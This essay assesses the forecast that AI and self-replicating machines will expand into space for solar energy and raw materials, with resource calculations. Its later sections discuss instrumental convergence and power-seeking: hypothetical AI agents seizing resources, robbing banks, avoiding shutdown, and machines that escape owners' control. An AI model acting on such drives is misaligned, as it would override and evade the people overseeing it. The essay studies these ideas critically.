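# Why solar energy and raw materials beyond Earth could draw self-replicating machines into space

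## The argument and the people who made it

Living things use a tiny part of the energy and raw material in the Solar System. Since the 1970s, several researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore predicted that advanced machines will one day do most of their building away from Earth, mining asteroids and running on sunlight that now misses the planet. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) told a general audience that AI systems which set their own goals "are going to go to the place where most of the physical resources are". He meant outer space rather than the biosphere (Earth's living things and the thin layer of surface, water and air they inhabit), because space contains almost all the matter and energy for building more robots, more AIs and more "self-replicating robot factories".

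Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose laboratories developed the long short-term memory network, a design that Google and other companies adopted for speech recognition and translation. He has made this argument in talks and interviews since at least 2016. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, had made most of it decades earlier. Both men pass quickly over steps where a sceptic would want to stop. Written out, the argument has four premises:

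1. Most usable energy and matter lies off Earth.
2. Some artificial systems, or their owners, will want much more of both.
3. Machines can reach these resources and multiply with them.
4. Beyond some scale, building there beats building on Earth.

Therefore they will build there.

Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. A company might own machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid, and want more power than it has, but still stay on Earth because building in a desert is cheaper at every size it reaches. The premise about wanting more covers owners as well as machines, so a firm that runs obedient machines for profit satisfies it just as well as a machine with ambitions of its own. The argument therefore does not depend on machines escaping human control.

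### Watts, joules and instrumental goals

"Energy" here can mean either an amount, measured in joules, or a rate, measured in watts and usually called power. One watt is one joule per second, so a machine that draws 100 watts for an hour uses 360,000 joules. Coal and uranium store energy that can be used quickly or slowly, while sunlight is a flow that is lost if it isn't collected as it arrives. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions, a total called the solar luminosity. Schmidhuber's favourite figure, that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, is a ratio of watts.

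A larger solar-powered factory needs more power, and so more collecting area, which must be built from a finite supply of matter. The argument depends on both sunlight and raw materials because machines turn rock into collectors, which power the machines that process more rock.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with its other goals, as most people seek money. Energy and matter look like strong candidates, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes the reasoning. Simple mathematical models treat an agent as separate from its surroundings and give it all the computation it needs, but real agents are part of their surroundings and have limited computing power. More resources for observing, acting and computing let an agent achieve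 more of its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that takes its own limits into account will choose actions that reduce those limits.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a thesis on how to keep AI systems from causing large side effects. It describes a superintelligence (an artificial system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) whose only task is to settle a mathematical conjecture. More time, security or computing power always makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps seeking more. In this example, though, the raw material is Earth. An instrumental goal gives an agent a reason to acquire more resources but doesn't determine where it gets them. The case for going to space depends on further premises about where the resources lie and what building there requires.

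### From von Neumann to Moravec

A self-replicating machine is a machine or factory that can make a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic in lectures from 1948 onwards, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed the manuscript and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The difficulty is that a machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself, and that plan would have to include a copy of itself, and so on without end.

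Von Neumann solved the problem by using one description twice. A constructor first follows the description as instructions to build another constructor, a copying device and a controller. The copying device then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller places the duplicate in the new machine, which can then repeat the process. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in much the same two ways. Von Neumann's result shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it assumes that suitable parts are within reach, whereas an asteroid supplies ore rather than parts.

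In a 1960 paper in *Science*, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with ever-growing needs would eventually surround its star with collectors, and that astronomers could look for their infrared glow. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he described a thought experiment in which a rocket lands one small machine on Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. The machine copies itself from materials it finds there, and its descendants ship ice to Mars using solar sails. A year later, academics and NASA engineers met in California to consider the engineering. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Will Pave the Way to Mars*, they envisioned factories that would cover the Moon, exploit the asteroid belt and build improved versions of themselves.

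In these schemes the machines work for people, who follow them into space or enjoy the products. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, proposed that the machines themselves be the settlers. People in space need heavy equipment that imitates conditions on Earth, he argued, while small, unprotected probes already cross the Solar System unharmed by vacuum, radiation or extreme temperatures. By his figures, Apollo cost forty billion dollars to put people on the Moon, and Viking cost one billion to land machines on Mars. The comparison is loose, since Apollo also had to bring its crews home and a Viking lander could do far less than an astronaut. But Moravec was thinking of future landers as capable as people, and for those the saving would be large.

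Moravec then turned to economics. Solar-powered machines would prospect among the asteroids and deliver ore to automatic plants, which would need no roof or walls. The plants would produce metals, semiconductors and plastics. Robots would make these into components, assemble the components into more robots and plants, and recycle whatever broke. If the machines reproduce faster than they wear out, Moravec noted, the system grows exponentially, and a small fraction of its output could make somebody "very, very rich". At this stage, the motive is profit for a human investor. Moravec expected the first space industries to employ people, but he also expected the high cost of keeping them alive there to steadily raise the ratio of machines to people until the work needed no people at all.

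Fourteen years later, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) stated the conclusion as "space will be theirs". According to Elon University's database of predictions, he delivered the piece to a conference of library technologists. He also raised a complication that later versions of the argument tend to omit. As machines spread, less of their territory remains undeveloped, and success depends increasingly on using the matter they already hold in finer ways. As an example, he put the number of atoms in the Solar System at about 10^56 and allowed 100 atoms for each bit of storage. A simulated city of a million people, with bodies and surroundings, would take about 10^24 bits, so the Solar System could hold 10^30 such cities.

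That count of atoms is roughly a hundred times the number in all the planets, so it includes the Sun's atoms. It also covers only storage and leaves out the power those minds would need to think. The timing is awkward for the resource argument, because Moravec placed the turn towards finer use after the expansion. If a machine could gain more by shrinking its circuits than by fetching another asteroid, it would have a reason to delay the expansion, perhaps for a long time.

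Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, added a different push. He pictured fully automated companies that face high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth, and that must also do enormous research to keep up with their competitors. Space relieves both pressures. Sunlit vacuum is as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics, he wrote, as it is lethal for the wet chemistry of living things. A company could send out a seed factory, the first set of machines from Earth, from which a larger industry can grow on local material and sunlight. (Moravec's own term was a "seed" colony.)

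The argument rests partly on physics and partly on tax policy. Voters who can tax a plant in Nevada could try to tax its owner's plant on an asteroid, or could lower the rate at home, and either would weaken the incentive to move into space. In Moravec's account, the companies also have human law built into their software and obey it, at least while they still have customers on Earth. When a parent firm fails, its division in space answers to nobody and is free to redesign itself. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", as quoted in Elon University's database.

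The biological half of Moravec's case has since passed into popular science. BBC Science Focus' *Why AI could be our best soldier* argues that artificial minds will need neither an atmosphere nor gravity, and may therefore develop their greatest powers in deep space. This inference is too quick, because doing without air only removes an obstacle to leaving Earth, and a reason to leave has to come from resources or costs.

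### Schmidhuber's version

In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, Schmidhuber called space "hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately designed robots" and contrasted its abundant resources with the small share of sunlight that reaches the biosphere. He expects machines to go there out of curiosity, not because of taxes or investors. For three decades he has worked on systems that invent their own experiments and earn rewards for solving problems they could not solve before. He holds that an AI without the freedom to choose its goals will never become as clever as one that has it. He thinks such systems will want to build more and bigger AIs, using materials found beyond Earth.

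A curious AI would not necessarily build anything, since it might be content with a good telescope and a modest computer. In his essay, Schmidhuber forecasts a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting aims. He expects most to be more interested in the opportunities in space, but some to remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it.

Both men welcome what they predict. Moravec called the machines humanity's intellectual progeny. Schmidhuber said in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that they would care about people roughly as people care about ants, and he considers it a privilege to watch the process begin. Their enthusiasm is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, though it does not make them wrong.

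### Incentive, action and date

Most versions of the forecast conflate three claims. The first is that there is an incentive to expand into space, because more energy and matter would help with many goals and most of it lies off Earth. The second is that a given system will act on that incentive, and the third is that it will do so by a stated date. Evidence for the incentive is only weak evidence that a system will act on it, and almost no evidence of when.

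Whether a machine acts on an incentive depends partly on its design. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes what an agent would choose if it pursued a goal without restraint and treated its own limits as obstacles. Engineers may be able to build agents that behave differently. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sorts possible futures by conditions like this, and one of its branches may depend on whether designers can artificially limit the tendency to acquire resources. Owners, regulators or a lack of money can also stop a system from doing what would serve its goals.

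Schmidhuber replies with an argument from selection, which does not depend on the design of any one system. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), he says that most AIs will have to go where the resources are, and that "Those who don't won't have an impact." Suppose that only one of a thousand systems leaves Earth. If it multiplies freely, nearly all machines will eventually descend from it, and it will matter very little that the others stayed. Moravec had said much the same about societies in 1978, arguing that those that sustain the fastest expansion sooner or later dominate.

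This is the best argument either man offers that machines with an incentive to expand into space would actually do so. It requires at least one system to be both willing and able to expand, and nobody to stop it while it is small. Selection also works only as fast as the systems can copy themselves, so it may take years or millennia. The argument doesn't support predictions about a particular AI built by a particular company.

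Schmidhuber's best-known date comes from a 2016 talk reported in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. He predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt in 2050, which would take about forty doublings from a single factory. He put the colonisation of the galaxy a few million years later, although the headline gives the 2050s for that too. By the following summer, in a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he was more careful about the start of the expansion and much bolder about the colonisation of the galaxy.

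| Year | Who | Forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Moravec | "Truly smart machines" | By 2010 |
| 1993 | Moravec | General-purpose robots with the brain power of a reptile | 2000–2010 |
| 1993 | Moravec | Robots that reason at a human level | 2030–2040 |
| 1993 | Moravec | Free growth of superintelligence in space | 2100 and beyond |
| 2016 | Schmidhuber, in Futurism | Trillions of factories in the asteroid belt | 2050 |
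| 2017 | Schmidhuber, in TelecomTV | Expansion into space begins | This century |
| 2017 | Schmidhuber, in TelecomTV | AI covers the galaxy | Within a few hundred thousand years |

Moravec's prediction for 2010 was wrong, and the household robots he expected in that decade did not arrive either. His method is partly to blame. He observed that evolution took about 300 million years for each of three steps, from the first neuron to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people. He matched these with the switching circuits of 1920, the computers of 1950 and the "semi-intelligent" machines of 1980, then added another thirty years to reach 2010. Schmidhuber uses a similar scheme in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*. He repeatedly divides the age of the universe by four, finds a milestone of life or technology near each result, and arrives at a turning point around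 2040. Both men chose their own milestones from many candidates.

The two estimates of how long machines would take to spread across the galaxy differ by a factor of about ten, so they require machines engineered for different speeds. The Milky Way is some 100,000 light years across. To cover it in a few hundred thousand years, machines would have to average a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, including stops, whereas a few million years would require only a few per cent of it. Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel by radio from transmitter to receiver, but he grants that delivering the receivers first will take considerable time.

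These missed and revised predictions don't change the incentive. Moravec could be wrong about 2010 and right that machines suit space better than people do. An accurate figure for the Sun's power output doesn't support the 2050 date either, because that date depends on how soon machines can mine, refine, assemble and repair without help. In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber told a twelve-year-old in the audience that AI behind a screen works well but AI in real robots does not work well at all. He said no robot could play football as well as the boy, or come to his house and fix the wiring. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, still lists energy, materials, equipment and maintenance among the field's essential constraints. A factory in the asteroid belt would have to manage all four without human help.

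## How much energy and matter lies beyond the Earth

Schmidhuber's claim that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light is easy to check using the size of Earth, the strength of sunlight here and the Sun's total output. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets standard values for all three.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

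From the Sun, Earth looks like a small disc. The day side is really a curved hemisphere, but it catches no more light than a flat disc of the same radius, because sunlight near the edge strikes the ground at a slant and spreads out. With an average radius R of about 6.37 million metres, the sum runs as follows:

- Area of the disc: πR² ≈ 1.27 × 10^14 m²
- Power it catches: 1.27 × 10^14 m² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 W
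- Share of solar luminosity: 1.7 × 10^17 W ÷ 3.828 × 10^26 W ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much power as Earth receives, so Schmidhuber is right that Earth receives "less than a billionth" of the Sun's output.

The fraction of the Sun's output that Earth catches is one of the most secure numbers in the argument. Satellites measure the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun to within about one watt per square metre. Astronomers calculate the Sun's luminosity by multiplying the measured value by the area of a sphere with that distance, d, as its radius. Earth, with radius R, therefore catches πR²/4πd², or (R/2d)², of the total. The strength of sunlight cancels out, so a revised estimate of the Sun's brightness would not change the fraction.

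Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He got the fraction from a chatbot and checked only that it had roughly the right number of zeros, but it agrees with the IAU values.

### What people and plants use

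People use very little power by comparison. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). That is an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts) over the year. Earth intercepts about 9,000 times as much power in sunlight, and the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much.

Plants and algae store energy in new growth at about 130 terawatts, some seven times the rate at which people use energy and less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This estimate combines a common textbook figure for new growth, about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year, with the roughly 40 kilojoules that such growth stores per gram of carbon. Both inputs are round numbers, so the result is accurate only to within a few tens of per cent.

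The biosphere stores little energy compared with the Sun's output. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of it would release as much energy as the Sun emits in about 60 millionths of a second, which is less than forty years of today's global energy supply.

Earth receives far more solar energy than people use. Clouds, ice and bare ground reflect roughly a third of it, and most of the rest falls on the oceans, but even one per cent of the total would be about ninety times what people use now. The Energy Institute reports that energy demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, an average of 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take about 380 years for demand to equal all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and another 900 years to equal the Sun's whole output.

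The 2.2 billion-fold surplus matters only for growth to thousands of times the size of today's economy. A company that wants ten times the world's present electricity could still find enough sunlight on Earth. Self-replicating machines might reach the larger scale much sooner than people would, since a 9,000-fold increase takes only about thirteen doublings.

### Weighing the asteroids and planets

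The difference between what Earth has and what lies beyond it is much smaller for matter than for energy. The best estimate of the asteroid belt's mass comes from *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018), which calculates it from the belt's gravitational pull on the planets. Radio signals to and from spacecraft fix the distances of the inner planets to within a metre or two, precisely enough to show the combined effect of thousands of asteroids on the planets' motion. Using more than 800,000 observations, Pitjeva and Pitjev put the belt at 4.008 × 10^-4 of Earth's mass. By the same method, they found that the Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune that includes Pluto, is almost fifty times heavier than the asteroid belt.

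| Matter | Mass (kg) | Multiple of the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|
| All living things, dry weight | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1/2,200,000 |
| Earth's land to a depth of 4 km | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.7 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 30 |
| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10^23 | 49 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 140 |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2,500 |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 790,000 |

The masses of the Moon and planets come from NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet*. IMCCE, the French institute that computes planetary positions, gives nearly identical values for Mercury and Earth in *Numbers about the solar system III*. For living things, Bar-On and colleagues double the mass of carbon to get the dry weight, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way. The figure for land is a rough upper limit on what miners could ever reach. It covers all the rock beneath the 29 per cent of Earth's surface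 that is not ocean, down to about the depth of the deepest gold mines, at the density of granite.

Earth has about 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt, and slightly more mass than Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon combined. Apart from the Sun, most of the solar system's matter beyond Earth is in the giant planets. Jupiter alone has more than twice the mass of all the other planets combined, but it consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, and lifting a kilogram out of its gravity takes about 28 times as much energy as lifting one out of Earth's.

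In a plan for robotic industry on the Moon, four NASA researchers claim that the Solar System has "literally billions of times more resources" than a single planet (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). That is correct for sunlight but far too high for matter, because all the planets together have only about 450 times Earth's mass. Including the Sun, which nobody knows how to mine, raises that to about 333,000 times.

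The case for using matter in space therefore depends on what machines could reach without digging up an inhabited planet. Stripping every continent to the depth of a gold mine would yield about two-thirds as much rock as the asteroid belt contains. That is less than a three-thousandth of Earth's mass, but nearly all the rest is too hot and under too much pressure to mine. The asteroid belt is uninhabited, and machines could mine small asteroids all the way through.

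Most of the belt's mass is in a few large bodies. According to the masses in *Updated IAA RAS Planetary Ephemerides-EPM2011 and Their Use in Scientific Research* (2013), the dwarf planet Ceres alone accounts for almost two-fifths of the belt, and the four heaviest bodies, including Ceres, for about three-fifths. Much of this material is buried deep, but the bodies' weak gravity makes it easier to reach. If Ceres had the same density throughout, the pressure at its centre would be about the same as five or six kilometres below Earth's surface, so a machine could in principle tunnel all the way through.

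The case for going into space for matter is weaker than the case for going there for energy. Earth can supply a few billion tonnes of iron, but mining 10^20 kilograms of rock here would wreck the land surface. For amounts in between, the choice between Earth and space depends on cost and on how much damage the miner's neighbours will accept.

### How sunlight weakens with distance

Resources in space are usable only where power, material and transport are available in the same place. Of these, solar power is the easiest to calculate. Sunlight spreads out as it travels, so at twice the distance it covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong. At d times Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361/d² watts.

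Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun, and it weakens with the square of that distance. Mercury orbits at 0.387 of Earth's distance, so sunlight there is 1,361 ÷ 0.387², or about 9,100 watts per square metre. The middle of the asteroid belt is 2.67 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so sunlight there is 1,361 ÷ 2.67², or about 190 watts per square metre. Across the belt, it falls from about 320 watts per square metre at the inner edge to about 130 at the outer edge.

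What this means for a factory is clearer in kilograms of metal. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, estimates that a simple plant would need 80 megajoules of electricity to extract a kilogram of aluminium from ore. Suppose that a collector of one square metre turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, an efficiency that Shubov also assumes for large-scale collection:

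| Place | Distance (Earth = 1) | Sunlight (W/m²) | Time to power 1 kg of aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 9,100 | 10 hours |
| Earth's orbit | 1 | 1,361 | 2.7 days |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 2.67 | 190 | 19 days |
| Kuiper belt | 44 | 0.7 | 14 years |

A factory in the asteroid belt needs about 48 times the collecting area of one near Mercury for the same power. It also has no great advantage in sunlight over a factory on the ground on Earth. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, the top of Earth's atmosphere receives 340 watts per square metre. This is a quarter of the 1,361 that a surface facing the Sun would receive there, because a sphere has four times the area of its disc. Air and clouds absorb or reflect some of this sunlight, so the average patch of ground gets roughly what a panel in the middle of the belt would get, and a sunny desert gets more.

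Mirrors can help, since a thin reflector weighs less than a solar cell and can concentrate weak light. But Shubov proposes nuclear power for Mars and the asteroid belt, and reserves concentrated sunlight for Mercury. Under this plan, the Sun's output would not be a reason for industry to settle in the belt. Industry there would need nuclear fuel such as uranium, either from Earth or from ordinary asteroid rock, which contains very little of it.

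Matter also runs out before sunlight does. Astronomers now call Dyson's cloud of collectors around a star a Dyson swarm. To catch all the Sun's light at Earth's distance, a swarm would need collectors with a total area of at least 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. If machines built it from the entire asteroid belt, each square metre would weigh about nine grams, roughly a tenth as much as office paper. Those nine grams would have to include the supports, wiring and engines as well as the cells or mirrors, and also the equipment that uses the power.

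Building closer to the Sun eases the shortage of material. A swarm at Mercury's distance needs only 15 per cent of the area required at Earth's distance, so the asteroid belt would supply 57 grams per square metre. Mercury itself would supply nearly eight kilograms per square metre, but only if builders could take the whole planet apart. A swarm that captured just a thousandth of the Sun's output would avoid this shortage and still collect over two million times the power that Earth intercepts.

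### What the rock contains

By weight, lunar soil is a little over two-fifths oxygen and about one-fifth silicon. Most of the rest is iron, aluminium, calcium and magnesium. These elements are useful for making glass, ceramics, structural metal and solar cells, but the metals are tightly bonded to the oxygen, and separating them takes a lot of energy. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar refineries to produce only crude "mongrel alloys".

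Hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen are scarce across most of the Moon, and industry needs them for plastics, rubber, many chemicals and some rocket fuels. The engineer Robert Zubrin argued in the 1990s that this scarcity, along with the energy needed to grow food, made factories with human crews impractical there. Metzger and colleagues reply that robots don't need food, and that spacecraft have since found large quantities of all three elements in polar ice. They conclude that the Moon has every element a healthy industry needs.

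The reply deals with Zubrin's objection but not with every shortage, because an element can be present but too thinly spread to be worth extracting. The ice survives in craters that sunlight never reaches, so machines digging there must get their power from somewhere else, perhaps by cable from a sunlit ridge.

Mercury is unusually rich in iron, but almost all of it is in the core. Shubov cites measurements of 0.6 to 1.7 per cent iron in the soil, so a tonne of iron would take 60 to 170 tonnes of soil, compared with less than two tonnes of good ore on Earth. Magnesium, at 8 to 17 per cent, and aluminium, at 5 to 10 per cent, would be easier to get. The soil also contains 1 to 3 per cent graphite, a form of carbon that can be used to extract iron from Mercury's minerals. Water is scarcer. The polar craters hold at least nine billion tons of ice, about a tenth of the water in Lake Geneva.

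Asteroids fill some of these gaps. Most belong to a dark, carbon-rich type that is usually a few per cent carbon by weight. Many of these also contain water in clay minerals, so they could supply raw materials for plastics and propellant. A smaller group contains native metal, an alloy of iron and nickel that needs no smelting because it never combined with oxygen.

Psyche is the best-known of the metallic asteroids. Shubov's claim that it contains 10^16 tons of nickel-rich "steel" calls for some caution. Psyche's total mass is only about 2.5 × 10^16 tonnes, so two-fifths of it would have to be metal, and no spacecraft has yet visited to check. Shubov's figure for the mass of the whole belt is also about a quarter higher than Pitjeva and Pitjev's. The alloy is not steel either, since steel is iron with a controlled amount of carbon. But even if his estimate of the metal were a hundred times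 too high, Psyche would still hold enough to match the world's present steel output for some 50,000 years.

Iron should be relatively easy to obtain beyond Earth. Earth's great advantage is in scarcer elements, which water did much to concentrate into ores. Hot water underground dissolved copper, zinc and gold from huge volumes of rock and deposited them in narrow veins. Tropical rain washed other elements out of the soil and left bauxite, the main ore of aluminium. The Moon has had no rain or seas to form such ores. Some asteroids had liquid water early in their history, but too little and too briefly to build up deposits on this scale.

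Melting concentrated a few elements in space. When large asteroids melted soon after they formed, nickel, cobalt and platinum sank with the iron into their cores, and later collisions exposed some of that metal. The same elements sank out of reach into Earth's core, so an asteroid may be a better place to mine them than anywhere on Earth.

For most other scarce elements, machines would have to process ordinary rock. Copper makes up roughly ten parts per million of lunar soil, so producing one tonne would take about 100,000 tonnes of soil, even with no waste. A mine on Earth whose ore is half a per cent copper needs 200 tonnes of ore. Plentiful energy can make up for poor ore, but machines would have to build more collectors to supply it. Designers can reduce this need by substituting more common elements. Aluminium, for example, is abundant on the Moon and carries current almost as well as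 copper. Substitutes are harder to find for the special elements in electronics, but the amounts needed are small and light enough that machines could import them from Earth.

No single place combines all these advantages. Metzger and colleagues note that the Solar System's formation sorted its resources into zones, and they expect factories in each zone to specialise and trade. Metal and rock are plentiful in the inner zones, where sunlight is strong, while water, ammonia and carbon compounds are most plentiful far out, where it is weakest. An industry that uses asteroid nickel, Kuiper belt nitrogen and the bright sunlight near Mercury must carry matter across hundreds of millions or billions of kilometres, and a slow cargo from the Kuiper belt could take decades to arrive.

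## Why a machine would want more energy and matter

Shipping nitrogen in from the Kuiper belt or building collectors near Mercury would take years before it brought any benefit, so someone or something needs a reason to start. That reason could come from three places. An AI system might have goals that more energy and matter would serve. Among machines that copy themselves, those that gather the most resources and make the most copies might come to outnumber the rest, whatever their builders intended. Or people might direct obedient machines to expand because it is profitable.

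### Goals that more resources would serve

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. So it has a reason to acquire both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

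He then extends the argument to space. A system that acquires resources early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Systems will therefore look for more, and "since most resources are ultimately in space", they will want to explore it and reach each region first. He leaves out the cost of getting there. A chess robot that can rent another data centre has no reason to mine an asteroid until cheaper sources run out.

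The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain things, such as resources and better technology, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal (a goal it seeks for its own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Once an agent can build a self-replicating probe, he argues, it would need only one successful launch to gain everything that the probe's descendants reach, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little value. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences around that planet, or computers to plan how best to use it.

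Bostrom adds, however, that an agent without efficient ways to reach or use resources may do better to stay where it is, and that one that starts late may find its rivals have already taken everything.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the idea into a theorem in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent adds up the value it places on the final state of each. Some actions in one region yield resources that the agent can use in another. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that uses some resources but eventually replaces them, as when a solar panel generates as much energy as went into making it.

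Let u be the best result the agent can get in all other regions without taking anything from this one. Let Δ be the most that this region's state could matter to the agent for its own sake. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u + Δ elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from this region. For a bare asteroid, Δ is close to zero under most goals, so almost any improvement on u is enough. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent no influence over a distant region until it has spent the resources the journey requires.

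Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof is short and depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent always finds the best plan and that only the final state counts, so a delay of a thousand years makes no difference. The theorem also applies only where there is a "cheap lunch", a plan that gains more resources than it uses. An asteroid mine does not qualify if it wears out before it returns the resources used to launch it. The theorem shows what a perfect maximiser would do with asteroids that yield a net gain, but engineers would have to determine whether asteroids do.

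### From useful to pursued

An agent may never pursue something that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that some things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents that do pursue something useful may also want only a limited amount of it, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

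Thorstad is arguing against the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity, and his example is somewhat less persuasive away from Earth. Mining an uninhabited asteroid doesn't rob anyone, so an agent with ordinary scruples could do it. His point about degree still applies, because a system might want one asteroid's worth of metal but not the rest of the belt.

He also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything in another region, plus more. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger region as the smaller. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

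Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike, so we can predict little about its choice from the number of states. Likewise, the rock in the asteroid belt could be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but an agent would want those options only if it had some use for the differences between them.

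Christian Tarsney accepts that power is a convergent goal, but argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that this often fails to predict behaviour, because many of an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring. He expects better predictions where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. On this view, the thesis would better predict the behaviour of a superintelligence that could claim the whole Solar System than that of a system choosing between a solar farm in Nevada and one in orbit.

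### Four agents

The strength of the incentive depends on what an agent gains from the next joule when it already has plenty.

An agent that wants to prove as many theorems as it can never finishes, so it can always use more computers and power. Better software does not remove its reason to expand. If a new algorithm doubles the number of proofs per joule, it also doubles the value of every new solar collector. Omohundro expects a system to divide its resources so that a little more would help equally wherever it was added. This agent might therefore spend years improving its software and chips before building a rocket, but it would eventually want one. If it instead wanted as many proofs as possible by Friday, it would stay on Earth.

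Bostrom gives the example of an agent with a goal it can complete, which is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could finish in a minute, but it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check again. He specifies that this happens only if checking has no downside that matters to the agent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the designers subtract 0.05 points for each check, the agent checks twice and stops. A small penalty is enough here, but the designers have to remember to include it.

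**A steep discount on the future.** Some agents value a reward less the later it arrives. If an agent discounts at a rate r per year, a payoff of X in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t today. Suppose that a seed factory costs 1 unit to launch and eventually returns 1,000:

| Discount rate per year | Worth today if it pays in 20 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 554 | 228 | 52 |
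| 10% | 149 | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 26 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

At an annual discount rate of 20 per cent, a thousandfold return in 50 years is worth about a tenth of the launch cost, so the agent does not launch. The project breaks even at just under 15 per cent, the growth rate of an investment that doubles about every five years. In general, waiting is worthwhile only if the industry's growth rate exceeds the agent's discount rate.

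Bostrom notes that discounting future rewards would not make an agent stop expanding once it had begun, because the agent would discount the resources used by a far-future probe as well as the probe's benefits. The important factor is the delay between each launch and its benefits. An impatient agent might therefore spread through the asteroid belt, where each step recovers the resources it used within a few years, but never send anything to another star. Turner and colleagues limited their conjecture about hoarding resources to agents that discount the future very little.

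An agent may gain less from each additional unit of resources, and its incentive to expand depends greatly on how much less. If it values every tenfold increase in power equally, going from Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output is worth more than nine such increases, which is still a strong incentive. But if its satisfaction has a ceiling and it is already 99 per cent of the way there, all the energy in the Solar System could add only the last 1 per cent. It would then do better not to expand if expanding carried more than a 1 per cent risk of losing everything it had, perhaps by starting a war with a rival. An agent whose returns never diminished would take the same gamble even if its chance of success were only one in two billion.

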